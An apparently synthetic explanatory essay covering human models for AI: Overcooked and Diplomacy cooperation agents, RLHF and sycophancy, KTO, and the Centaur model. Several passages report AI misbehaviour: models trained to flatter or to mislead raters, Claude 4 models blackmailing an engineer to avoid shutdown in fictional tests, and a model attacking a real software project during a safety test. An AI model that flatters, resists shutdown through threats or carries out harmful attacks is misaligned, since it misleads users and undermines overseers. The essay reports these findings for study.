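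Recent work uses cognitive models in this way, though so far on simulated people. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) starts from a psychological theory that people plan using only the objects they consider worth attending to. Under this theory, a driver who crosses a patch of ice may not have taken it into account. If we assumed unlimited attention, we would have to conclude that the driver accepted the risk. The program was given the rewards of the task and data from 1,000 simulated drivers who made 125 trips each. It accurately estimated their tendency to ignore traffic cones but did worse on parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that even drivers with a habit of ignoring parked cars usually paid attention to them, so the habit seldom showed in their driving.

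Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, did something similar for memory. Their simulated user saw an object at the start of a maze and had to remember it to choose the correct exit. Using fewer than 100 observed steps, their program could estimate how quickly the user forgot, and an assistant could then decide whether to give a hint or direct advice. But they gave the program the task and the general form of the forgetting in advance. Both Banerjee and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues used psychology to narrow down the possible planners while assuming the goals.

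Adding psychological detail to a model of behavior can still leave other sources of error. Skalse and Abate used hidden loans to show that a slightly wrong figure for someone's patience can lead to a badly wrong reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this result to a wide class of models of behavior, so a model with a realistic account of attention could still have the same problem.

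A more basic objection is that even a complete description of the steps doesn't show which are beliefs and which are preferences. Armstrong developed this in a companion post, also called *Learning human preferences*. He distinguishes knowing what an agent does in every situation, knowing the process inside it, and knowing which parts of that process are beliefs and which are preferences. In the poker example, Alice's program is easy to interpret because its parts have names like "chance of winning". The brain's parts have no such names, and it may not have a separate part for preferences.

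Researchers can better separate goals from errors by adding assumptions, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that shouting and a red face indicate anger. Some cognitive scientists favor a more systematic standard called resource rationality, the theory that people make the best use of limited mental resources, which would count many apparent biases as sensible shortcuts. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this standard could narrow down the possible planners in theory, but that doing so would be extremely difficult in practice. They also objected that the theory assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

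The objection about labels matters less for some errors than for others. Suppose psychologists could find out whether someone bought a burger because they wrongly believed the healthy meal had sold out or because the smell tempted them. Almost everyone would call the false belief an error, so a model that detected it would be useful immediately. If the smell was the reason, the psychologists would still have to decide whether to trust the person's choice at the shop or the one they make when ordering ahead.

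## Overcooked, a test of whether a human model improves cooperation

Machines that work with people also need human models to predict what those people will do. Here researchers can measure fairly directly whether a human model helps. They give a person and an agent (a program that chooses actions in a game) the same known goal, then compare how teams score when the agent has trained with a human model and when it hasn't. Much of this work uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen.

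### Why a strong player can be a bad partner

Programs that learn chess by playing themselves can beat people without training against them. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that this works because chess is competitive. The program prepares for the opponent's best reply, so a mistake by the opponent can only help it. In one example, a program plays for a score of 3 and gets 7 because its opponent errs. When the players share a score, a mistake lowers it for both. An agent that aims for 8 points and relies on its partner to respond correctly may end up with 1.

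In this version of Overcooked, a cook puts three onions in a pot, waits for the soup to cook, pours it into a dish and carries it to the serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points. Cooks can move in four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

One of the kitchens, Coordination Ring, is a narrow loop around a central counter. The cooks have to travel between opposite corners, and they can both go clockwise or counterclockwise. An agent that trains with a copy of itself settles on one direction for each part of the job, and since its partner does the same, it never learns what to do when someone comes the other way. When it meets a person carrying an onion in the opposite direction, it keeps walking into them until they give way.

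In another kitchen, the self-trained agents used only one of the two pots and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the other.

### Training with an imitation of people

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, with about 16 usable games for each kitchen. They trained a network on half the recordings to predict a person's next action, much as Maia predicts people's chess moves. They then trained a new agent with this network as its partner. For comparison, they trained some agents with copies of themselves and others in populations of three.

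Carroll and colleagues first tested the agents with a second imitator, a simulated person built from the other half of the recordings. The agents that had trained only with other agents scored very well with agents like themselves but far worse with this imitator. The agent that had trained with the first imitator did much better with it. They also tried a planning program, which did well when it had an exact model of its partner. When it used the first imitator as its model and played with the second, it often got stuck in loops and scored far lower, even though both imitators were built from the same kind of data.

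Sixty people recruited online then each played with one kind of learning agent. The agent trained with the imitator scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but only after the researchers removed 41 games. In many of these, people mostly got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, its advantage over the self-trained agent was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Some people will also do this to agents released to the public, so the weaker result may be more realistic.

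The advantage was also smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around a stubborn partner, which the simulated person couldn't do. People can adapt in ways that a score doesn't show. In an experiment in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people with an AI partner tended to deliver the dishes and leave the onions to the agent, with no visible effect on the team's score.

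Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The imitator behaved more erratically than a trained agent, so it may have helped simply by exposing its training partner to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but accepted that enough variety might recover most of the lost performance without any human data.

### Varied partners without human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested this idea at DeepMind with a method they called fictitious co-play:

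1. Train 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself. Because they start from different random settings, they can settle on different habits.
2. Keep three versions of each agent: untrained, half-trained and fully trained.
3. Train a new agent with all 96 versions. These partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The researchers had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with partners trained by different methods. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than any other teams, including those whose agent had trained with an imitator of people. The imitator-trained agent still beat the self-trained one, as it had in Carroll and colleagues' study. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent, though their preference for it over the imitator-trained agent was barely significant.

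Without the less skilled partners, the agent's deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game with a simulated person and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. So fictitious co-play does contain a human model, though a crude one, not fitted to data, in which people differ in habits and skill. The experiment compared 96 artificial partners with a single imitator trained on a few recordings. It shows that varied partners can beat one narrow imitation of people, but it doesn't rule out that human data could help. Strouse and colleagues suggested combining artificial partners with human data.

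### Partners who prefer tomatoes

All the partners in fictitious co-play learn to maximize the game's score, although some are bad at it. Strouse and colleagues warned that the method might produce poor partners for tasks that people approach with other aims. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) presents a kitchen where this happens. The cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away, so onion soup earns points faster. Every partner in the fictitious co-play pool learned to cook only onions. When a person started a tomato soup, the resulting agent added onions to the pot and ruined it.

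Yu and colleagues gave some of their artificial partners hidden reward functions, with random values for events such as picking up a tomato. They trained an agent to score well with these partners and with ordinary ones. With a scripted partner that only ever put tomatoes in pots, the new agent averaged 278 points, compared with 16 to 23 for three earlier methods. In tests with 60 volunteers, it was the only agent that ever correctly added a tomato to a person's half-finished tomato soup. When people chose onions, it scored about the same as the other agents.

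The paper proves that for any fixed way of playing, there is a hidden reward function that can produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann used a similar fact to show that behavior alone can't reveal what someone wants. For Yu and colleagues it was an advantage, because they only needed partners that behaved in many different ways and didn't have to work out any real person's goal. They still had to choose which events a partner might care about, which took some knowledge of the game.

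### Combining human and artificial partners

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, trained a network to summarize a player's style as a short list of numbers and to imitate a player with any such list. Choosing new numbers produces new partners, including blends of the players in the data. The network can learn from artificial players, from people or from both. Eighty people played with the resulting agents in two difficult kitchens, with these average scores:

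| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Kitchen with onions and tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Artificial players rewarded for being varied | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| New partners generated from those players | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| One imitator of people | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| New partners generated from human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| New partners generated from both | 91.1 | 93.1 |

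The agent trained with one imitator of people beat fictitious co-play in both kitchens, whereas Strouse and colleagues had found the opposite. Liang and colleagues used only 8 independently trained agents instead of 32, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. When Strouse and colleagues tried 8, deliveries with a simulated person fell only from 10.6 to 9.1. The kitchens and the software also differed, so we can't tell from either experiment which method is better in general.

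Combining human and artificial data gave the highest score in both kitchens and required only a few dozen human games. But in the kitchen with tomatoes, the lead over the single imitator could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

Training with varied partners helps only if they differ in the ways people do. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced a method for finding partners with distinct habits. In a test with 25 people in Coordination Ring, its agent scored higher than people did on average with an expert human partner. But when Liang and colleagues tried the method in the kitchen with tomatoes, it scored only 27.1. The method avoids combinations of partners that could ruin each other's work, as an onion cook and a tomato cook can, so its agents never learned to use tomatoes.

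### Varied kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had also guessed that an agent trained in many different kitchens might learn more general habits of cooperation, even if its only partner was a copy of itself. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) with a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens, so the agent keeps meeting new ones and can't rely on a memorized route.

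Eighty people played with the agent in two kitchens it had never seen. It scored higher than fictitious co-play agents trained in those same kitchens, but lower than an agent trained there with E3T, the best existing method. E3T makes the training partner act partly at random and trains the agent to predict its partner's actions. People still rated the agent trained in varied kitchens as the better partner, and it bumped into them less. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to people may have lowered its score, since following a partner's poor strategy leads to poor results.

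In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained an agent in varied kitchens with varied partners. They also trained it to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does. In tests with 73 people, it scored highest of six methods. It could predict people's movements better than chance, and a measure of its partner's skill, read from the agent's network, loosely matched how much experience people said they had. The agent had therefore learned a rough model of its partners without human data. The other five methods didn't use human data either, so the experiment doesn't show whether recordings of people would have improved the agent further.

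### Diplomacy and the limits of self-play

Human data seems to matter more in the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers. Players reveal their moves at the same time, and their units can support one another's attacks. Researchers at Meta studied a version without messages, so players could signal their intentions only through their moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned entirely by self-play. It became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, which is purely competitive. In the seven-player game, a single program trained on human games lost badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA did no better than average against six programs trained on human games. DORA's way of playing worked well among its own copies but was very different from the conventions people use.

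Starting from an imitation of human play and then continuing with self-play didn't solve the problem. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, found that the program still drifted away from conventions that work with people. They therefore penalized departures from human play throughout training and planning. Each simulated player chooses its behavior π to maximize

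u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the player's expected reward given what the others do, and τ is the behavior of a network trained to imitate people. As in Hong and colleagues' formula, D measures how far the player's behavior π is from τ, and λ sets how large the penalty is for that difference.

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is worth 1 more. With λ = 1, a player who does best under this formula chooses B 23% of the time. With λ = 0.25, that rises to 86%. If people chose the two moves equally often, the formula would reduce to the noisily rational model, with β equal to 1/λ. The method therefore adds people's habits to that model, so an unusual move needs a larger advantage to become likely.

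The resulting program, Diplodocus, used a range of values of λ to model the other players and a low value for its own moves. It could predict human-like play from the others while searching for better moves of its own. Meta tested two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third in a rating of all participants.

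### When variety is enough

Overcooked has few conventions for the cooks to agree on, such as which way to walk and which pot to fill. Researchers can generate artificial partners with most of the plausible habits, and a person's habit usually becomes obvious within seconds. Diplomacy allows far more conventions, and people may use only a small fraction of them, so a pool of artificial players could easily miss the ones people use. Bakhtin and colleagues give the extreme example of language, since agents that invented one through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English. As of 2022, they knew of no method that could compete with people in a large cooperative game without human data, though one may be possible.

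These experiments support the claim that a better human model can improve results, but they provide little evidence that cognitive science could supply one. Although Carroll's coauthors included the cognitive scientists Ho and Griffiths, their human model was a network that copied recorded actions, as was Meta's. None of the tests with people included an agent whose human model came from a psychological theory of how people plan or divide up work.

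The agents were also always given the measure of success. Yu and colleagues' agent helps a person make tomato soup because that is the best way to score points with such a partner. It can do this without working out whether the person likes tomatoes or just hasn't noticed that the onions are closer. A helpful assistant would need to find out, because in the second case it should point out the onions.

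## Human ratings in the training of language models

The agents in Overcooked and Diplomacy always had access to the game's score. A chatbot has no such score, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train it on people's judgments of which answer is better. Like inverse reinforcement learning, RLHF infers what people want from what they choose, and it uses an equally simple model of how people choose.

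### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Training begins with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers usually train it on examples of good answers, then proceed as follows:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Raters do this for thousands of prompts.
2. A second network, called the reward model, reads each prompt and answer and gives the answer a score. A training program adjusts the network's weights until the scores fit the raters' choices.
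3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The formula that links scores to choices usually comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The formula is the two-option form of the noisily rational model with β fixed at 1. For each comparison, the training program calculates a loss of −ln P, where P is the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. The loss is large when the reward model's scores made that choice very unlikely.

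Suppose raters compare a flattering answer with a blunt one that is equally accurate, and choose the flattering one 60% of the time because of its tone. If the reward model scores both the same, its average loss is 0.693. If it scores the flattering answer 2 points higher, the loss rises to 0.927, because the model then assigns too low a probability to the blunt answer, which raters chose 40% of the time. The loss is lowest, at 0.673, when the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the reward model learns to score the flattering answer 0.41 points higher for its tone.

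In the last step, the language model's behavior π changes to maximize

average reward − λ · D(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the language model before this step. The penalty stops the model from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well. Meta's Diplomacy program used the same formula, with an imitation of human players in place of π₀. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model originally flattered half the time, the gap of 0.41 has these effects:

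| Penalty λ | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

Training can therefore turn a slight preference among raters into something the chatbot does almost every time. Some developers skip this training and instead have the model write several answers, then show the user the highest-scoring one. With four answers, the user in this example would see flattery 94% of the time, however small the gap was.

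### What the formula assumes about raters

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer a single value that is the same for all raters and doesn't depend on which answer it is compared with. It treats any choice of the lower-valued answer as random error.

But different groups of raters could produce the same 60%. Everyone might like flattery a little. Six raters in ten might love it while the others can't stand it, and then a developer should probably let users choose. Or all the raters might prefer the blunt answer on reflection but be swayed by a pleasant tone when rushed. The reward model would learn the same gap of 0.41 from each group.

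Raters often disagree. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and found that their raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The formula treats the disagreement as noise, even if some of it reflects lasting differences in what people want.

Psychologists have found that how much people value an option depends on the other options available. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed that people choose an option more often when the experimenter adds a decoy that resembles it but is slightly worse. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, so a poor answer could have made a similar but better one more attractive.

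The preferences people report also depend on how a researcher asks. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that many people chose a safe bet over a risky one, then put a higher price on the risky one. Psychologists took such reversals as evidence that people often construct a preference when asked, rather than recalling one they already have. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover reported a similar problem with ratings of chatbot answers. They had people score answers separately and also choose between them, and the scores and choices implied different preferences about 60% of the time.

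### Errors that raters share

Rating is tiring work, and checking an answer properly can take longer than writing it. Voudouris and colleagues include satisficing, Simon's term for settling for good enough, among the habits that distort feedback. In 2019, OpenAI researchers led by Daniel Ziegler encountered what looks like an example. They trained a model on people's ratings of summaries, and it learned to copy whole sentences from the articles being summarized. Raters liked the results, apparently because they treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

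In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo varied how assertive answers were and found that raters noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive ones. Training can teach a model to exploit this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to questions about long passages. RLHF did not make the model better at the task, but it made people accept wrong answers 24% more often.

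Psychologists can warn developers about such errors, but they can't yet supply a formula to replace Bradley and Terry's. Voudouris and colleagues write that researchers have rarely applied the literature on biased judgment to open-ended text. A developer who wanted to correct for a confident tone would still have to measure its effect on their own raters.

### Sycophancy

The best-known consequence of RLHF's simple human model is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in all five chatbots they tested. They also found that raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views in the comparisons developers use for training, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

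In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it praised almost anything users wrote. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Users had seemed to like the new version in tests before the release. The company had optimized for users' immediate approval and had no sycophancy test that could have blocked the release.

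In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common sycophancy is when people ask language models for advice. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Reddit users may be harsher than a typical friend, so the gap might have been smaller with another comparison group.

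The same researchers had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic model or one that wasn't. People who talked to the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They still trusted the model more and were more eager to use it again. In a preprint of almost the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants also rated the sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality.

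This result raises Armstrong's question about biases and tastes. A developer could say that people simply like support and that a good chatbot should provide it. But that support badly serves a user who wants to stay friends with the other person. The rating won't reveal this, because the user gives the answer a high score at the end of the chat, before the harm appears.

Models can also be sycophantic about plain facts. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites work in which follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" led models to change their answer 46% of the time and lowered their performance by 17%. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes "regressive" sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer after the user objects, from "progressive" sycophancy, in which it gives up a wrong one. The 17% drop in performance suggests that many of the changes were regressive.

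Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably prevent sycophancy. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested three models on questions where the user stated a false belief. When a model had been unsure of the answer, it was more likely to adopt the user's mistake with reasoning switched on than with it off. With reasoning on, Alibaba's Qwen did so in 56% of these cases.

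### How much of the blame belongs to ratings

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a bias among raters makes a chatbot more sycophantic. With light optimization, it does so if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. The average score depends on how strongly raters prefer each answer, not only on how often agreement wins. Suppose raters favor the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is obviously dangerous. The average gap is then

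0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) = −0.09

so training makes the chatbot agree slightly less, although agreement usually won. Heavy optimization depends more on the very highest scores, so a few agreeing answers that score extremely well can reverse this.

The researchers then tested publicly available reward models. They added a mistaken hint from the user to factual questions, such as a wrong answer followed by "but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models scored the accepting answers higher on average for 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers to these questions and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased with the number of answers. The same procedure reduced sycophancy on the other questions.

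So the reward models favored the truth on most questions, and RLHF can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the ratings even stronger support. In the preference data it examined, raters mostly rewarded agreement where it was appropriate, which weakens the claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Giving a model a profile of the user, however, raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

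The two papers may be compatible. Users are often right, so raters who care only about accuracy will often reward agreement too. A reward model could learn agreement as a shortcut from sensible ratings, then reward agreement with users who are wrong. If so, a better model of raters' biases wouldn't help much, and developers would do better to collect more examples of mistaken users.

Some sycophancy may be unrelated to approval. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that language models often shift their answers toward a claim in the prompt, whether or not the user believes it. When a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, the models more often sided with the source. A chatbot trained only to please would presumably side with the user. Models need to use the information in a prompt, so reducing sycophancy carelessly could make them ignore useful information.

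Engineers can also reduce sycophancy without explaining it. Shapira and colleagues proved that subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim is the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the flattery example, a penalty of 0.41 would return the model to flattering half the time. This penalty is a small error model of the kind Christiano asked for. However, the program has to identify which claims are false and which answers endorse them, and training may produce wording that a faulty detector misses.

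Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten problems, including sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the problems, even on tests the agents had not used, and did better than methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each. Psychological theory seems unnecessary for reducing a failure once there is a good test for it. Someone still has to decide what counts as a failure, and studies of people, such as Cheng and colleagues', can help.

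### Kahneman–Tversky optimization

A more direct way to use psychology is to replace the human model inside the training method. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, did this with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. People in this theory judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and losses weigh more. For an outcome z and a reference point z₀, the perceived value is

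(z − z₀)^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 · (z₀ − z)^0.88 for a loss

The numbers are medians from experiments with money. Winning $100 has a perceived value of about 58, and losing it about −129. Because the exponent is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and the curve flattens in both directions.

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) applies a similar curve to a chatbot's answers. It doesn't need comparisons, only a label of good or bad for each answer, and it has no separate reward model. For each answer, the program calculates r = ln(π/π₀), which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the model's own answers. The program then tries to increase

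σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good answer, and σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad one

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and β sets how quickly it flattens. The program can also give good and bad answers different weights.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion weights. The table shows one model's scores on school mathematics problems and on a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks.

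| Method | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a curve that doesn't flatten for losses | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with bad answers weighted double | 47.0 | 30.5 |

The data format doesn't explain KTO's gain over DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues made KTO's labels by splitting up the same comparisons that DPO used, so KTO received less information. KTO still outperformed DPO when they discarded one answer from every pair, which halved the data. The format's main advantage is that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are much cheaper to collect than careful comparisons.

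Prospect theory explains only part of the gain. The theory is best known for loss aversion, but KTO gives gains and losses equal weight by default. Giving bad answers double weight, close to the human figure of 2.25, cut the reasoning score from 52.6 to 30.5. The researchers also left out the theory's account of how people misjudge probabilities and replaced its value curve with one easier to compute. They kept the reference point and the S shape, and the S shape mattered most on the mathematics problems.

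The S-shaped curve may have helped for a reason unrelated to how people value things. Suppose a rater labels a bad answer as good by mistake, and the model gives that answer a very low probability, so that β(r − z₀) is −5. The curve is almost flat there, with a slope of about 0.007, so training on the label hardly changes the model. The logarithmic curve used in DPO has a slope of 0.99 at the same point, so training would change the model much more to fit the mistake. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer this resistance to bad labels as one explanation of their results, and a statistician might have chosen the S-shaped curve for that reason without having heard of prospect theory.

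KTO also does not solve the problem of flattery. If people give a thumbs-up to flattering answers, KTO trains the language model to flatter. Its model of people describes how strongly they feel about an answer, but not why they might be wrong.

### Judging by regret

RLHF can also train robots and game-playing programs, with raters comparing short clips of behavior instead of written answers. Researchers usually assume that raters prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one closer to the best possible behavior.

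Suppose a delivery van starts ten steps from its destination and loses 1 point per step. In one clip it drives three steps toward the destination, and in the other it drives three steps away. The van loses 3 points in both clips, so the usual formula predicts that raters will choose each half the time. But after the first clip the van has seven steps to go, for a total loss of 10 points, and after the second it has thirteen, for a total loss of 16. The smallest possible loss is 10, so the first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 6. If the formula uses the difference in regret instead of the difference in reward, it predicts that raters will choose the first clip 99.8% of the time, which is surely closer to what people would do.

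The paper proves that, with unlimited data from raters who follow the regret model, a program can identify the best behavior. The usual model lacks this guarantee in several common situations. The regret model also fitted real people's preferences better and led to better learned rewards. A more accurate model of people therefore improved the result, though the paper left the use of the regret model with large neural networks to later work.

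The improvement doesn't carry over to ordinary chatbot ratings. When raters compare two complete answers to the same prompt, both answers start from the same point and nothing remains to be done afterward. The best possible score is the same for both and cancels out, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. The regret model could matter more for AI agents that do long tasks, where a rater may judge unfinished work. But the model assumes the rater knows the best way to continue, which becomes less likely as the tasks get harder.

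### Training on written principles

Some developers would answer that these repairs address an old method. A language model has learned much about human values from text, so its developers can write down principles and have the model apply them. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model replaced human raters in judging which answers were less harmful, using a written list of principles. This approach doesn't need a theory of raters' errors, but it relies on the model's understanding of people.

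*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this approach at Anthropic. The company's Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of their training in good behavior was RLHF on ordinary chats, which did not prepare them for situations where they could act on their own.

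The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, but this only reduced bad behavior from 22% to 15%. Using the reward model from RLHF to choose the examples worked even less well, apparently because that model evaluated such situations poorly. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate of bad behavior fell to about 3%.

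In a different kind of example, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice based on its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. Training on these examples reduced bad behavior to about 1%, with one twenty-eighth of the text the earlier approach needed for the same result. Claude wrote the answers and then revised them to fit the constitution. Without the revision, the rate of bad behavior was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

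These results support the claim that models learn more from reasons than from examples alone, as does a study by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026). They trained models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave them identical examples of good behavior. Depending on the documents, the models could learn different values. As Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest, the examples alone did not determine which values the models learned.

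Training on written principles still depends on human judgment. People write the principles, and the model interprets them using what it has learned from human writing. Companies also still collect ratings, and a reward based on users' approval can undo careful work, as it did in the GPT-4o update.

It is also uncertain how far this training generalizes. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, while training on advice improved both. Seven months later, in December, Lindsey (2026) wrote for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

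Such failures don't always come from misunderstanding what people value. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute replayed the scenario and told Mythos that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often, even though it often said when asked separately that attacking would be harmful. A more accurate model of human raters would help reduce the flattery that people reward, but it is hard to see how it would have stopped an attack that Mythos could already identify as harmful.

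## Centaur, a language model trained to predict people in experiments

The human models used to train chatbots and game-playing agents each cover one narrow activity, such as picking the better of two answers. Centaur is meant to cover almost everything people do in psychology experiments. Forty researchers, most of them cognitive scientists, made it by training Meta's language model Llama on records of participants' choices. They released a first version in 2024 and published their results in *Nature* in July 2025. According to Cathleen O'Grady's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a news article in *Science*, they chose the name because a centaur was the closest mythical beast to a half-llama, half-human creature. The researchers quote Newell on the need for a unified theory of the mind, but they built their model from data instead of writing rules by hand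 as he had.

### From experiments to transcripts

For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues first rewrote 160 published experiments as text. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, and each transcript covers one person's whole session. One transcript starts with instructions to choose repeatedly between two slot machines, B and C, and win as many points as possible. It then records that the participant pressed C and lost 8 points, pressed B and got nothing, pressed B again and won 1 point, and so on.

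According to an earlier version of the paper, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), the researchers chose only experiments that had public data on every choice and lost little when written as text. These criteria favor tasks that people can do by reading and pressing keys. The participants also came mostly from rich Western countries.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion weights, to predict each key a participant pressed from everything earlier in the transcript. They left the original weights unchanged and trained small added components called adapters. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has about 67 million weights, but its adapter has only about 131,000 because it compresses the inputs into eight numbers and then expands them again. Together, the adapters were 0.15% of the size of the original model. The training program corrected them only for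 errors in predicting participants' choices, not for errors in predicting the instructions. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

Binz and colleagues scored each prediction as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice. Lower scores are better. A probability of 80% scores 0.22, 50% scores 0.69, and 10% scores 2.30. Developers train reward models with the same formula.

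### How well Centaur predicts

The researchers kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and tested Centaur on them. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. For comparison, they used Llama without the extra training and a set of 14 specialized models, including a version of prospect theory and several models of learning from reward. These are the average scores:

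| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions from a law school test | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

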